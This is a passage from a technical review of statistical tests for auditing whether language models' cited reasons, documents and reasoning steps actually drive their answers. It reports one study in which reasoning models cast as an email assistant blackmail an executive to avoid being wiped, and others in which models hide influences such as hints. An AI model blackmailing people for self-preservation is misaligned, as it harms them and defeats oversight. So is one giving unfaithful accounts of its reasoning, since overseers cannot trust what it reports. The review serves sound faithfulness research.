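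Luo and colleagues point out that removal does not address cases where the model cites a concept that had no effect. Removal also treats concepts as separable, so an applicant's gender could still influence the answer through a phrase like "maternity leave".

### Investigating unexpected behaviour

The experiments so far start from an explanation or a list of attributes, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from strange behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from real users, and uses a language model to look for anything unexpected. An AI agent then proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

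In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that adds a random number to a parameter called "min", misstating the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

CHIVE uses fixed thresholds instead of p-values. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moves it by at most 15. The researchers leave out the cases in between. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, two sets of 30 responses will differ by 50 points or more only about once in 7,000 comparisons. However, a claim can count as false even if the edit has a small effect. A shift of five points, as large as the biggest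 gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4, would usually fall below the lower threshold.

Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results of the agent's edits as correct, not its explanations. They used those results to train models to predict whether an edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so the training gave no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers.

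### What a CRT would add

The table lists the hypothesis that each study tests and whether the study controls errors across many reasons.

| Study | Null hypothesis | Control across many reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | None tested formally. A score of zero means that mentions are unrelated to a word's effect. | No |
| Matton and colleagues | None tested formally. A score of zero means that citation rates are unrelated to effects. | No |
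| Rauba and colleagues | Both prompts give the same distribution of outputs. | Bonferroni recommended, but not applied to the roles |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Adding a concept turns no into yes as often as yes into no. | Bonferroni |
| Basu and Chakraborty | The highlighted words preserve the prediction no better than random words do. | Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% |
| Luo and colleagues | None | No |
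| Karvonen and colleagues | None. Fixed thresholds decide. | No |

In several of these experiments, the researchers produced both versions of each prompt, so redrawing the tested attribute amounts to reshuffling the labels "original" and "edited". Rauba and colleagues already do this, so a CRT would add little to their tests. It would add more to Matton and colleagues' data. An auditor could reshuffle the labels on the 100 responses to each pair of versions, compute a p-value for every concept in every question, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This would help to separate weak influences from noise, although a test with 50 responses per version would still miss many weak influences.

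On Arcuschin and colleagues' pairs, a CRT that counts the flips in each direction is an exact version of the test they used. A CRT whose statistic combines religion with income could also detect a bias that helps religious applicants with high incomes and hurts those with low incomes.

The CCT data need a slightly different test, because the open question there is whether explanations are more likely to mention the inserted words that have larger effects on the answer. For each sentence, the auditor could shuffle the record of which inserted words the explanations mentioned, then recompute the correlation. This compares words only within the same sentence, whereas the ordinary CCT also compares words across sentences and so can be positive for the wrong reason. For example, an ambiguous sentence might lead to both unstable answers and long explanations that mention everything.

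To replace the test in *ICE* with a CRT, the auditor would need a model of how the words in a review depend on their context. The conclusion would also be different, because when many words in a review matter, the highlighted ones can all be influential and still do no better than a random set.

A CRT could give false reassurance when used with the removal method. The final answer depends only on the shortened text, so given that text, it is independent of everything the second model deleted. The null hypothesis is therefore true by construction, even if "maternity leave" still reveals the applicant's gender. To find such leaks, the auditor would have to change the applicant's gender and every phrase that depends on it in the original text, then rerun the whole procedure.

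CHIVE's agent chooses its edits instead of sampling them from a known distribution, so a CRT has no distribution to redraw them from. An auditor could take a cause that the agent proposed, such as the parameter names, assign it at random across many new prompts and run a CRT on the answers. This would give a p-value for the proposed cause, but a CRT does not generate hypotheses, so the agent would still be useful for finding causes to test.

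A CRT also would not correct mistakes in deciding what the model cited. In most of these studies, another language model decides this, and Matton and colleagues found that theirs sometimes made mistakes. If it overlooks an indirect reference to gender, the auditor will wrongly report that the explanation left gender out, even if the p-value for gender's influence is very small.

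## Experiments on cited documents

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes identifying documents that support a statement (corroborative attribution) from identifying those that led the model to make it (contributive attribution).

Wallat and colleagues call a citation post-rationalised if the model answered from memory and then looked for a matching document, perhaps only by comparing words. A document found this way may not support the answer. For example, the model might cite a document about Berlin's nightlife for the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

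### Planting words in another document

To look for shallow matching, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model built for retrieval-augmented generation, appended it to a document that gave no evidence for the claim, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document came from an unrelated search, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

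These figures lack a control for documents the model might have cited anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

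This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on one set based on web pages. Without the planted words the rate was zero, because the model always gave the same answer to the same input and had not cited that document for that claim. Three search agents, trained from the same model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, did no better.

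The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another claim. The researchers had chosen these documents because the model cited them, so without planting it cited all of them somewhere in the answer. After planting, it cited 79% to 90% of them, but this high rate does not by itself show post-rationalisation. It cited only 11% to 20% of them for the claim in question.

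Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their results. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, the model may cite it because it was instructed to cite a passage that contains the claim. The experiment also tests only how the model chooses its citation. A model could get the answer from the article about Ledger and then cite the wrong document.

A document's position in search results can also seem to affect citations more than it does. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) recorded web searches by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which cited 85% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a results list and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Selvam and Ghosh then swapped the order of the documents in 113 pairs, where an automated check had found that both supported the same fact, and had the model write the answer again. The higher position raised a document's chance of being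 cited by 7.9 percentage points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In another 56 pairs, the difference was zero. Most of the original gap probably arose because search engines put better documents first.

When Selvam and Ghosh reran identical inputs, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a document changed. Tests of citations therefore need repeated runs too.

### Changing a fact in the documents

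In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a three-step method to test where an answer came from, rather than where its citation pointed.

1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages, and find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false value. By default, this moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
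3. Ask again. If the model gives the false value, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, count it as coming from memory. Otherwise, discard the case.

For example, the researchers changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated 1967.

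One experiment tested six small open models from 2024 on 800 questions each. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from the models' memory.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
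| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often when answering from memory as when using the passages, so the presence of a citation is almost no evidence of where a claim came from. Larger Qwen models tended to rely more on memory, but the Llama model relied on it most, despite being smaller than the largest Qwen.

The usual automatic check on citations uses a separate model to judge whether the cited passage entails the claim. Abbas and colleagues tested how well this check identifies claims that came from memory instead of the passages. They measured its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. The check scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and guessing scores 0.5.

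The experiment mainly shows that these checkers miss a changed number. The edits had removed the remembered value from every passage, so an accurate checker would have detected the contradiction. Three other checking models did little better. The researchers instead explain the result by arguing that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect the check to fail on ordinary documents, where even a perfect checker would accept a post-rationalised citation, but it does not explain the failure on the edited ones.

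### How the edit affects the result

An early version of the experiment changed the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give 2029 as the year of the games, and a model that read 2016 in the title would seem to have remembered it. Blind human labelling revealed the mistake. Changing the titles as well, and dropping questions that contained the value, reduced the measured rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for the Llama model.

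The rate also depended on the size of the edit. Moving the year by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the corresponding rates were 8.5% and 17.6%. Not repeating an absurd date is reasonable, and it does not show that the model ignored the original passage.

Qwen2.5-14B flagged the edits in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. In these cases it reported the false value, gave the value it had memorized and stated that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these claims as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20%. The other models flagged edits in at most five cases each, but current models are far more capable and may do so more often.

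The results also depend on the prompt's instructions about which source to trust. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took questions that each of 15 systems could answer correctly without documents, then supplied a passage edited to support a wrong answer. When the prompt allowed GPT-5.6 to override the documents with its own knowledge, it adopted the wrong answer to about 8% of one set of trivia questions. When the prompt made the documents the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken, it did so for about 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from about 6% to 16%. An auditor should therefore keep the deployed system's instructions when substituting values, because otherwise the test would measure how the model resolves conflicts under different instructions.

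Even with the right instructions, a model that follows an edited passage may not have used the original one. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, and for 191 of these it still followed the edit. It may have been answering from memory until the passages contradicted what it remembered. The rates in the table could therefore underestimate how often citations are post-rationalised in ordinary use.

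### Removing documents

Leave-one-out attribution removes one document at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that removes single sentences and measures the change in the model's whole distribution over the next word. On average, this method was about 10% more accurate than earlier ones at finding the sentence labeled in a dataset as the source of the answer. However, the labels show which sentence supports the answer, so a high score does not establish that the model used that sentence.

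In Abbas and colleagues' tests on six models, leave-one-out identified claims made from memory with an AUROC of only 0.541 to 0.667. Removing all the passages and measuring the change in the model's uncertainty about the disputed number worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Even that was too weak for warning readers, because most of the flagged claims would have been false alarms.

Leave-one-out can fail when a fact appears in two documents, since removing either one leaves the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random combinations instead. Their method, ContextCite, divides the context into d sources, which may be documents or sentences, and works as follows:

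1. Toss a fair coin for each source, and remove the sources that come up tails. Record the result as a list v of ones and zeros.
2. Without generating a new answer, compute the probability p that the model gives to its original answer with the remaining sources, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts the values from step 2 from the lists in step 1. Each source's coefficient is its score.

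The lasso works well with few runs because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs predicted the effects of removing sources at least as well as the alternatives. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But the auditor has to repeat the process for each answer, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes, and the scores come without p-values.

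ContextCite did no better than leave-one-out at recognising answers from memory. Its AUROC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance, with 64 runs per claim on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing a document takes away its support for every possible answer at once, but a model that already knows the fact can still give it. The method measures whether the answer depends on a source being present, rather than where the model got the answer.

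### An exact test from random inclusion

ContextCite's coin tosses provide what a CRT needs, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not use them this way. Let V_j be 1 if document j is present in a run and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be the answer. The null hypothesis for document j is

P(Y | V_j, all other V) = P(Y | all other V).

Because the auditor tossed a separate coin for each document,

P(V_j = 1 | all other V) = π_j,

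where π_j is the inclusion probability that the auditor chose. The model-X assumption therefore holds exactly, and the auditor can run an ordinary CRT by redrawing document j's column of ones and zeros with the same probability. All the documents can share the same runs of the model.

Nobody has to estimate the distribution of text for this test. The wording of each document stays fixed, and only its presence is random.

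The auditor needs to flip a separate coin for each document. If the auditor always included exactly three of five documents, knowing which of any four were included would reveal whether the fifth was. Every redraw would then return the original value, and the p-value would always be 1.

The answer is a better choice for Y than its exact probability because of the determinism objection. For whole documents, separate p-values are more useful than knockoffs, because knockoffs require a minimum number of findings and few answers depend on that many documents.

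### Five documents, two with the same fact

Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1987 and cites document A. Documents A and B both give that year, while C, D and E cover other topics. The model did not learn the year in training, so it answers 1987 if it is given A or B, and "I don't know" otherwise.

Leave-one-out detects no effect from any of the five documents. Removing either A or B leaves the other in place, and the remaining three are irrelevant, so the answer is 1987 every time. Rauba and colleagues' permutation test could give a p-value for each removal, but it would miss A and B for the same reason.

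Suppose the auditor runs the model 32 times, tossing a fair coin for each document in each run to decide whether to include it. A simple test statistic for a given document is the number of runs in which its presence agrees with the answer, meaning that it is present and the answer is 1987, or absent and the answer is something else. A redrawn coin agrees with the answer half the time whatever the answer is, so under the null hypothesis this number has the same distribution as the number of heads in 32 tosses.

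Five documents have 32 possible combinations. If each combination came up once, the results would be:

| Document | Answers of 1987 when present | Answers of 1987 when absent | Agreements | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 24 | 0.0035 |
| B | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 24 | 0.0035 |
| C, D or E | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 16 | 0.57 |

Documents A and B both pass a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.01 for five tests. Real coin tosses would be less even, and with 32 runs, A and B each have only about a 59% chance of passing. With 64 runs, the chance is about 97%.

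An auditor who notices in advance that A and B share a fact can do better by testing A only on the runs without B. A's column then matches the answer in all 16 runs, and the p-value is 1 in 65,536. The test is still valid because the redraws don't change B's column.

If the model always gave the same answer to the same input, the auditor could skip the coin flips and run all 32 combinations. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe removing every possible combination as the most faithful approach, but an impractical one for long contexts. With 20 documents, there are already over a million combinations.

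The inclusion probability affects what the test can find. If a fair coin decides whether to include each document, about half of the documents are missing in a typical run, which may be unlike any input the deployed system receives. Including each document with probability 0.8 is more realistic, but A and B are then both missing in only 4% of runs instead of 25%, so the test needs many more runs to detect the effect of either.

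A small p-value for A means that its presence affects the answer with at least some combinations of the other documents. When all five documents were there, the model could still have taken the year from B instead of A. If the model could give the year without the documents, it would answer 1987 in all 32 runs. Each document would then have about 16 agreements, and the test would show no influence from any of them.

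### Deleting, substituting or redrawing

Besides deleting a document at random, the auditor could change the fact in it or replace it with another document that the search might have returned. All three methods can give an exact test if the auditor controls the randomness, but they test different null hypotheses.

For a substitution test, the auditor draws a year at random from ten plausible ones before each run and writes it into both A and B. The statistic is the number of answers that match the year drawn. If the answer does not depend on the documents' contents, each run has a one in ten chance of a match. For example, a model that always answers 1987 will match only when the auditor draws 1987. A model that copies the year will match every time, so three runs are enough for a p-value of 0.001.

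To redraw from a retrieval pool, the auditor replaces A in each run with a random document from, say, the 50 best search results. Every run then contains real documents with no false facts. But B still gives the year, so a model that reads B will answer 1987 whatever replaces A. Even without B, the problem of common values remains, because if 45 of the 50 documents give the year, replacing A will rarely change the answer.

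The auditor also has to draw the original document from the pool at random. A search engine does not choose its top result at random, so comparing that document with random replacements does not give a valid p-value for the CRT's null hypothesis.

| Change | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Does the answer ever depend on having this document? | Misses documents that repeat what the model already knows. |
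| Substitution | Does the answer follow what the documents say? | Creates a conflict that the original documents did not contain. |
| Redrawing from a pool | Does it matter which of the available documents the search returned? | Misses documents whose content is common in the pool. |

Substituting plausible false values comes closest to testing whether a cited fact came from the documents. It can also test whether the model cited the document it followed. The auditor draws separate years for A and B, then checks whether the year in the answer matches the one in the cited document. However, the documents then contradict each other, and a model may treat them differently from documents that agree.

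## Experiments on reasoning steps

The main obstacle to testing free text is that nobody knows the distribution of the tested passage. An auditor who can run a reasoning model can avoid this obstacle, because the model itself writes each step from the prompt and the steps before it.

### Drawing new steps from the model

Suppose the screening model writes 40 steps before it answers, and step 12 is "Four jobs in eight years suggests a lack of commitment." Let Z be the prompt and the first 11 steps, let X be step 12, and let Y be the answer. The model drew X from P(X | Z). In on-policy resampling, the auditor restarts the model after step 11 with the same settings, so the new step 12 also comes from P(X | Z). *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that restarting a model from its own earlier text introduces no distributional shift. The model-X assumption therefore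 holds exactly, even if the model never writes the same 11 steps again.

An auditor could test whether the criticism in step 12 matters as follows.

1. Stop the model after step 11 and let it finish 100 times. Each of these continuations is a rollout.
2. For each rollout, record the answer and whether the new step 12 criticises the job changes.
3. Compute the difference in the yes rate between rollouts with and without the criticism.
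4. Shuffle the record of criticism among the rollouts many times, recompute the difference each time, and calculate the p-value with the CRT's formula.

Shuffling is valid here because every rollout has the same Z. It was wrong for postcodes because it broke their link with degrees. A rejection also shows that the step influenced the answer. The rollouts start out identical and the model makes a fresh random draw for each word, so no hidden factor can affect both the step and the answer.

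No published study appears to have run this test on a cited reason. Researchers usually compare rollouts that start just after the original step with rollouts that start just before it, so the model writes a new step. If the step has no effect, both groups have the same distribution of answers, and the permutation test by Rauba and colleagues gives a valid p-value. The auditor must be able to restart the model partway through its reasoning, and the resampling studies below all use open-weight models.

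As with common values of an attribute, resampling reveals little about a predictable step. If the model writes the same step again with probability r, then

difference between the groups = (1 − r) × (effect of writing this step instead of another).

If r is 95% and writing something else would change the yes rate by 60 percentage points, the two groups differ by only 3 percentage points. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets each part right every time. Every part is necessary for the answer, but resampling shows no effect for any of them. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) calls a zero effect for a step that never changes "the absence of a measurement".

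### Total and direct effects

Suppose step 12 of a model's reasoning says that an applicant lacks a required certificate, step 13 concludes that she doesn't meet the requirements, and the model answers no. If an auditor replaces step 12 and lets the model rewrite everything after it, the change in the answers is the step's total effect. If the auditor instead keeps the later steps word for word, the change is its direct effect. The total effect may be large while the direct effect is close to zero, because step 13 still says that she doesn't meet the requirements.

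The total effect is easy to sample because the model writes from left to right. For a CRT of the direct effect, the auditor would have to draw step 12 given the text on both sides of it. By Bayes' rule,

P(step | earlier, later) ∝ P(step | earlier) × P(later | earlier, step).

The auditor can compute both factors from the model's probabilities, but the second makes nearly every alternative step very unlikely. If a new step 12 lowers the log-probability of each later token (a word or part of one) by 0.1 nats on average, then 200 later tokens are together about 500 million times less likely than they were after the original step. Almost every redraw would therefore return the original step, and the test would have no power.

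The auditor could force a different step into the text anyway, but the model would rarely write the resulting reasoning. In an invented example from Mahale, a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. If the auditor changes the earlier step and keeps the later one, the model would have produced that combination only 10% of the time. The figure falls to 1% if the later step copies the earlier one 99% of the time, so the direct effect becomes harder to measure as the reasoning becomes more coherent.

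Mahale's example also shows why both groups need many rollouts. When effects are measured against the outcome of a single run, an irrelevant step gets the same total effect as the decisive one, because restarting the model before the irrelevant step also resamples the decisive step. With two sets of rollouts, the expected outcome is 0.5 with or without the irrelevant step, while the decisive step raises it from 0.5 to 0.95.

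### Finding the sentences that matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. For each sentence S, they compared 100 rollouts that included it with 100 in which the model wrote a replacement T. They left out rollouts where T meant roughly the same as S, and defined

importance(S) = D_KL[P(answer | T differs from S) ‖ P(answer | S)],

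where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Leaving out the similar replacements corrects for the dilution by 1 − r, but few rollouts remain if the sentence is predictable. The researchers warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its 13th sentence, where it started converting the number to decimal. This greatly raised its chance of reaching the right answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, missed the importance of the 13th sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation.

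To estimate direct effects, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how its predictions of later sentences changed. These effects correlated weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods measure different things. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

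### How many rollouts a trace needs

Suppose an answer appears in 62 of 100 rollouts with a step and in 48 of 100 without it. The usual test for two proportions gives

z = (0.62 − 0.48)/√(2 × 0.55 × 0.45/100) = 1.99,

and a p-value of about 0.047. An exact permutation test gives about 0.065, because the usual test treats the counts as continuous.

Even the smaller p-value, 0.047, is not significant after correcting for 40 steps. The Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would count 0.047 as significant only if at least 38 of the 40 steps had p-values that small.

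An auditor needs about 194 rollouts per group without a correction, or about 410 with the Bonferroni cut-off, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 62% and 48%. A trace of 40 steps has 41 starting points, because rollouts that include step 12 can also serve as the rollouts without step 13. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences.

| Length of trace | Rollouts from each point | Total rollouts |
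|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 100 | 4,100 |
| 40 steps | 410, for 80% power after correction | 16,800 |
| 144 steps | 100 | 14,500 |
| 144 steps | 483, for 80% power after correction | 70,000 |

The average solution had 4,208 tokens. If rollouts average half that length, the 14,500 rollouts for one solution total about 30 million tokens.

Using each batch twice makes the p-values of neighbouring steps dependent, as with any tests that share a comparison group. Separate batches would avoid this but nearly double the amount of text to generate.

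### Stated motives for blackmail

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test a reason models gave for their behaviour. They gave four reasoning models the role of an email assistant that learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed him, and their reasoning included sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

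If the researchers removed such a sentence, the model might express the same idea later. They therefore resampled wherever the idea reappeared, and defined the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds it took for the idea to stop reappearing. They measured the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the idea never reappeared.

Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was also very low, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that blackmails the executive in about half of its rollouts, this divergence corresponds to a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

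This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's stated motive may have little to do with its decision, but it has limits. Detecting a 4-point shift for one sentence would take about 2,500 rollouts in each group, so the result relies on averages over many sentences. It also depends on which measure is used. Under the simpler one from *Thought Anchors*, all categories of sentence had about the same importance. The newer one selects rollouts by what the model wrote later, and rollouts that never return to an idea may also differ in other ways. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim that it rules out self-preservation. A model could also respond to the threat in the emails without writing about it.

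### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Many earlier experiments inserted sentences that the researchers had written into a model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues compared such off-policy edits with on-policy ones, using sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many possible next sentences and picked ones with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or from the same model in a different context.

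Off-policy sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail, while some on-policy sentences reduced it to zero. An auditor who inserted only handwritten sentences might therefore conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning. The on-policy sentences may also have worked better because they referred to the plan at hand, as in "However, that's speculative."

The immediate effects differed less. The model changed its plan after 67% of the on-policy sentences and 65% of the handwritten ones. On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often, 65% of the time compared with 55% for on-policy sentences. Off-policy edits are therefore not always weak, but their effects are a poor guide to the effects of the model's own sentences.

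### Influences that the reasoning does not mention

In a hint experiment, researchers add a suggested answer to a question and, if the model changes its answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the suggestion. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it changed their answer, compared with earlier figures of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the method used.

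Macar and colleagues studied how an unmentioned hint affects a model's reasoning. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose one reasoning trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, first with the opening sentence of that trace, then with the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time.

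As Macar and colleagues added more sentences from a hinted trace, the hinted answer usually became gradually more common, with no single sentence responsible. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. However, the researchers had chosen traces that ended in the wrong answer, and such a trace could lead the model towards that answer even if no hint had produced it. Repeating the experiment with unhinted traces that end in the same wrong answers would show how much of the rise is due to the hint.

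Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and found that it reduced the effect of the reasoning on the answer. They asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, whether the narrator of each of 100 personal stories was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one reasoning step that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 points. With a hint that an expert thought the narrator was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time.

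These results are consistent because every rollout is exposed to the hint while it is in the prompt, so replacing a reasoning step changes little. When the researchers remove the hint, the reasoning can still carry the hint's influence to the answer. A test of reasoning steps may therefore detect no effect because something in the prompt already determines the answer.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in job screening. They varied the name on eight résumés to signal race and gender, and had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview the applicant. They grouped similar sentences from thousands of reasoning traces and measured how the rate of yes decisions changed after each group. On one résumé, the model became 5.9 percentage points less likely to say yes after noting that the applicant was bilingual. The sentences it wrote more often for Black women than for White men tended to raise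 the yes rate (correlation 0.25, p = 0.004). The name could affect the decision by changing which qualifications the model discussed, although models almost never mention race or gender in such reasoning.

The same analysis shows why correlation with the answer is a poor measure of a step's influence. A sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a "no" answer 99% of the time but has almost no effect on that answer, because the earlier steps have already determined it.

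### Steps with little effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, estimated how many steps in ordinary reasoning make no difference to the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average size of the two changes in probability.

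Suppose a step checks an earlier calculation. With the earlier steps intact, changing the check lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.93. With the earlier steps altered, the same change lowers it from 0.40 to 0.10. The score is the average drop, (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. The first drop is small because the earlier steps already support the answer, so the second comparison shows more clearly that the model can use the check.

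The researchers call steps with very low scores decorative. In a 2026 revision covering newer models, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on a set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On competition problems, only 6.4% of an older model's steps scored above 0.3.

Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, which supports the claim that the model did not need to reread them, though it may still have needed to write them. A plan can lead the model to a calculation that stays in the shortened trace, so deleting the plan afterwards does no harm. Making the model answer immediately can also miss a step's role in producing later steps, as the hexadecimal example showed.

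Other 2026 studies report very different shares of steps that affect the answer. Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps on mathematics problems shifted the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on chains of invented facts, changing the model's internal representation of one step to that of a different fact without changing the words. A step counted as determining the answer if the model then gave exactly the answer that the different fact implied, and 76.9% of steps met this test. The same change at a random position produced the implied answer 11.3% of the time, while editing the words produced it 88.2% of the time.

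The difference between 2% and 77% comes partly from the tasks and partly from the methods. Each step in a chain of invented facts has one correct value, which a competent model will nearly always write. Resampling would usually return that value and find no effect, whereas forcing a different value shows that the model uses the step. So even when resampling finds few important steps, the model may still use the others.

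The important steps are also hard to spot by reading. Du and colleagues describe two sentences from one trace that both raise the possibility of an error. One had no effect, and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did only slightly better than chance. Uncertainty about the answer may be a warning sign, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less certain answers tended to depend more on steps that did not logically support them, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. It found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness.

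### Error control across steps

Neither *Thought Anchors* nor *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* gives p-values for the effects of individual steps. *Thought Branches* gives p-values only for patterns across the résumés. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane give one for the difference between their two methods. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of AI agents, tests differences between experimental conditions by randomly flipping the sign of each episode's result, but does not correct for multiple comparisons.

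Du and colleagues control errors across steps by assuming that the probability of the final answer stays level except for a few sudden jumps, which lets them pool the rollouts on either side of a possible jump. They set the sensitivity so that at most 2% of simulated traces without a jump appear to have one. They keep a jump only if it is at least 95% likely to exceed 10 percentage points and they can attribute it to a single step. In simulations, the method found about half of the 15-point jumps and 96% of the 30-point jumps, and it flagged a step in fewer than 0.04% of traces where nothing changed.

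The method handles gradual change poorly. In a simulation where the probability rose steadily over five steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to one step 81% of the time. *Thought Branches* found that unmentioned hints had this kind of gradual effect, so the method could attribute a bias to one sentence when it is spread over many.

Computing p-values from the *Thought Anchors* data would require no new rollouts, since the auditor only has to reshuffle the answers. But with 100 rollouts from each point and a Bonferroni correction for 40 steps, a shift would have to be about 29 percentage points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

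An auditor can avoid most of the rollouts by testing only the steps that the final answer cites. If it cites four of the 40 steps, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0125. Detecting a difference between 62% and 48% with 80% power then takes about 276 rollouts from each of eight starting points, or about 2,200 in total instead of 16,800.

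## Observational tests on activations and generated text

In the experiments on words, documents and reasoning steps, researchers changed something and ran the model again. Sometimes an auditor has only records, such as text the model has already written or its activations (the numbers that each layer of a neural network computes and passes to the next). Several recent papers run conditional independence tests on such records.

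### Knockoffs on sparse autoencoder features

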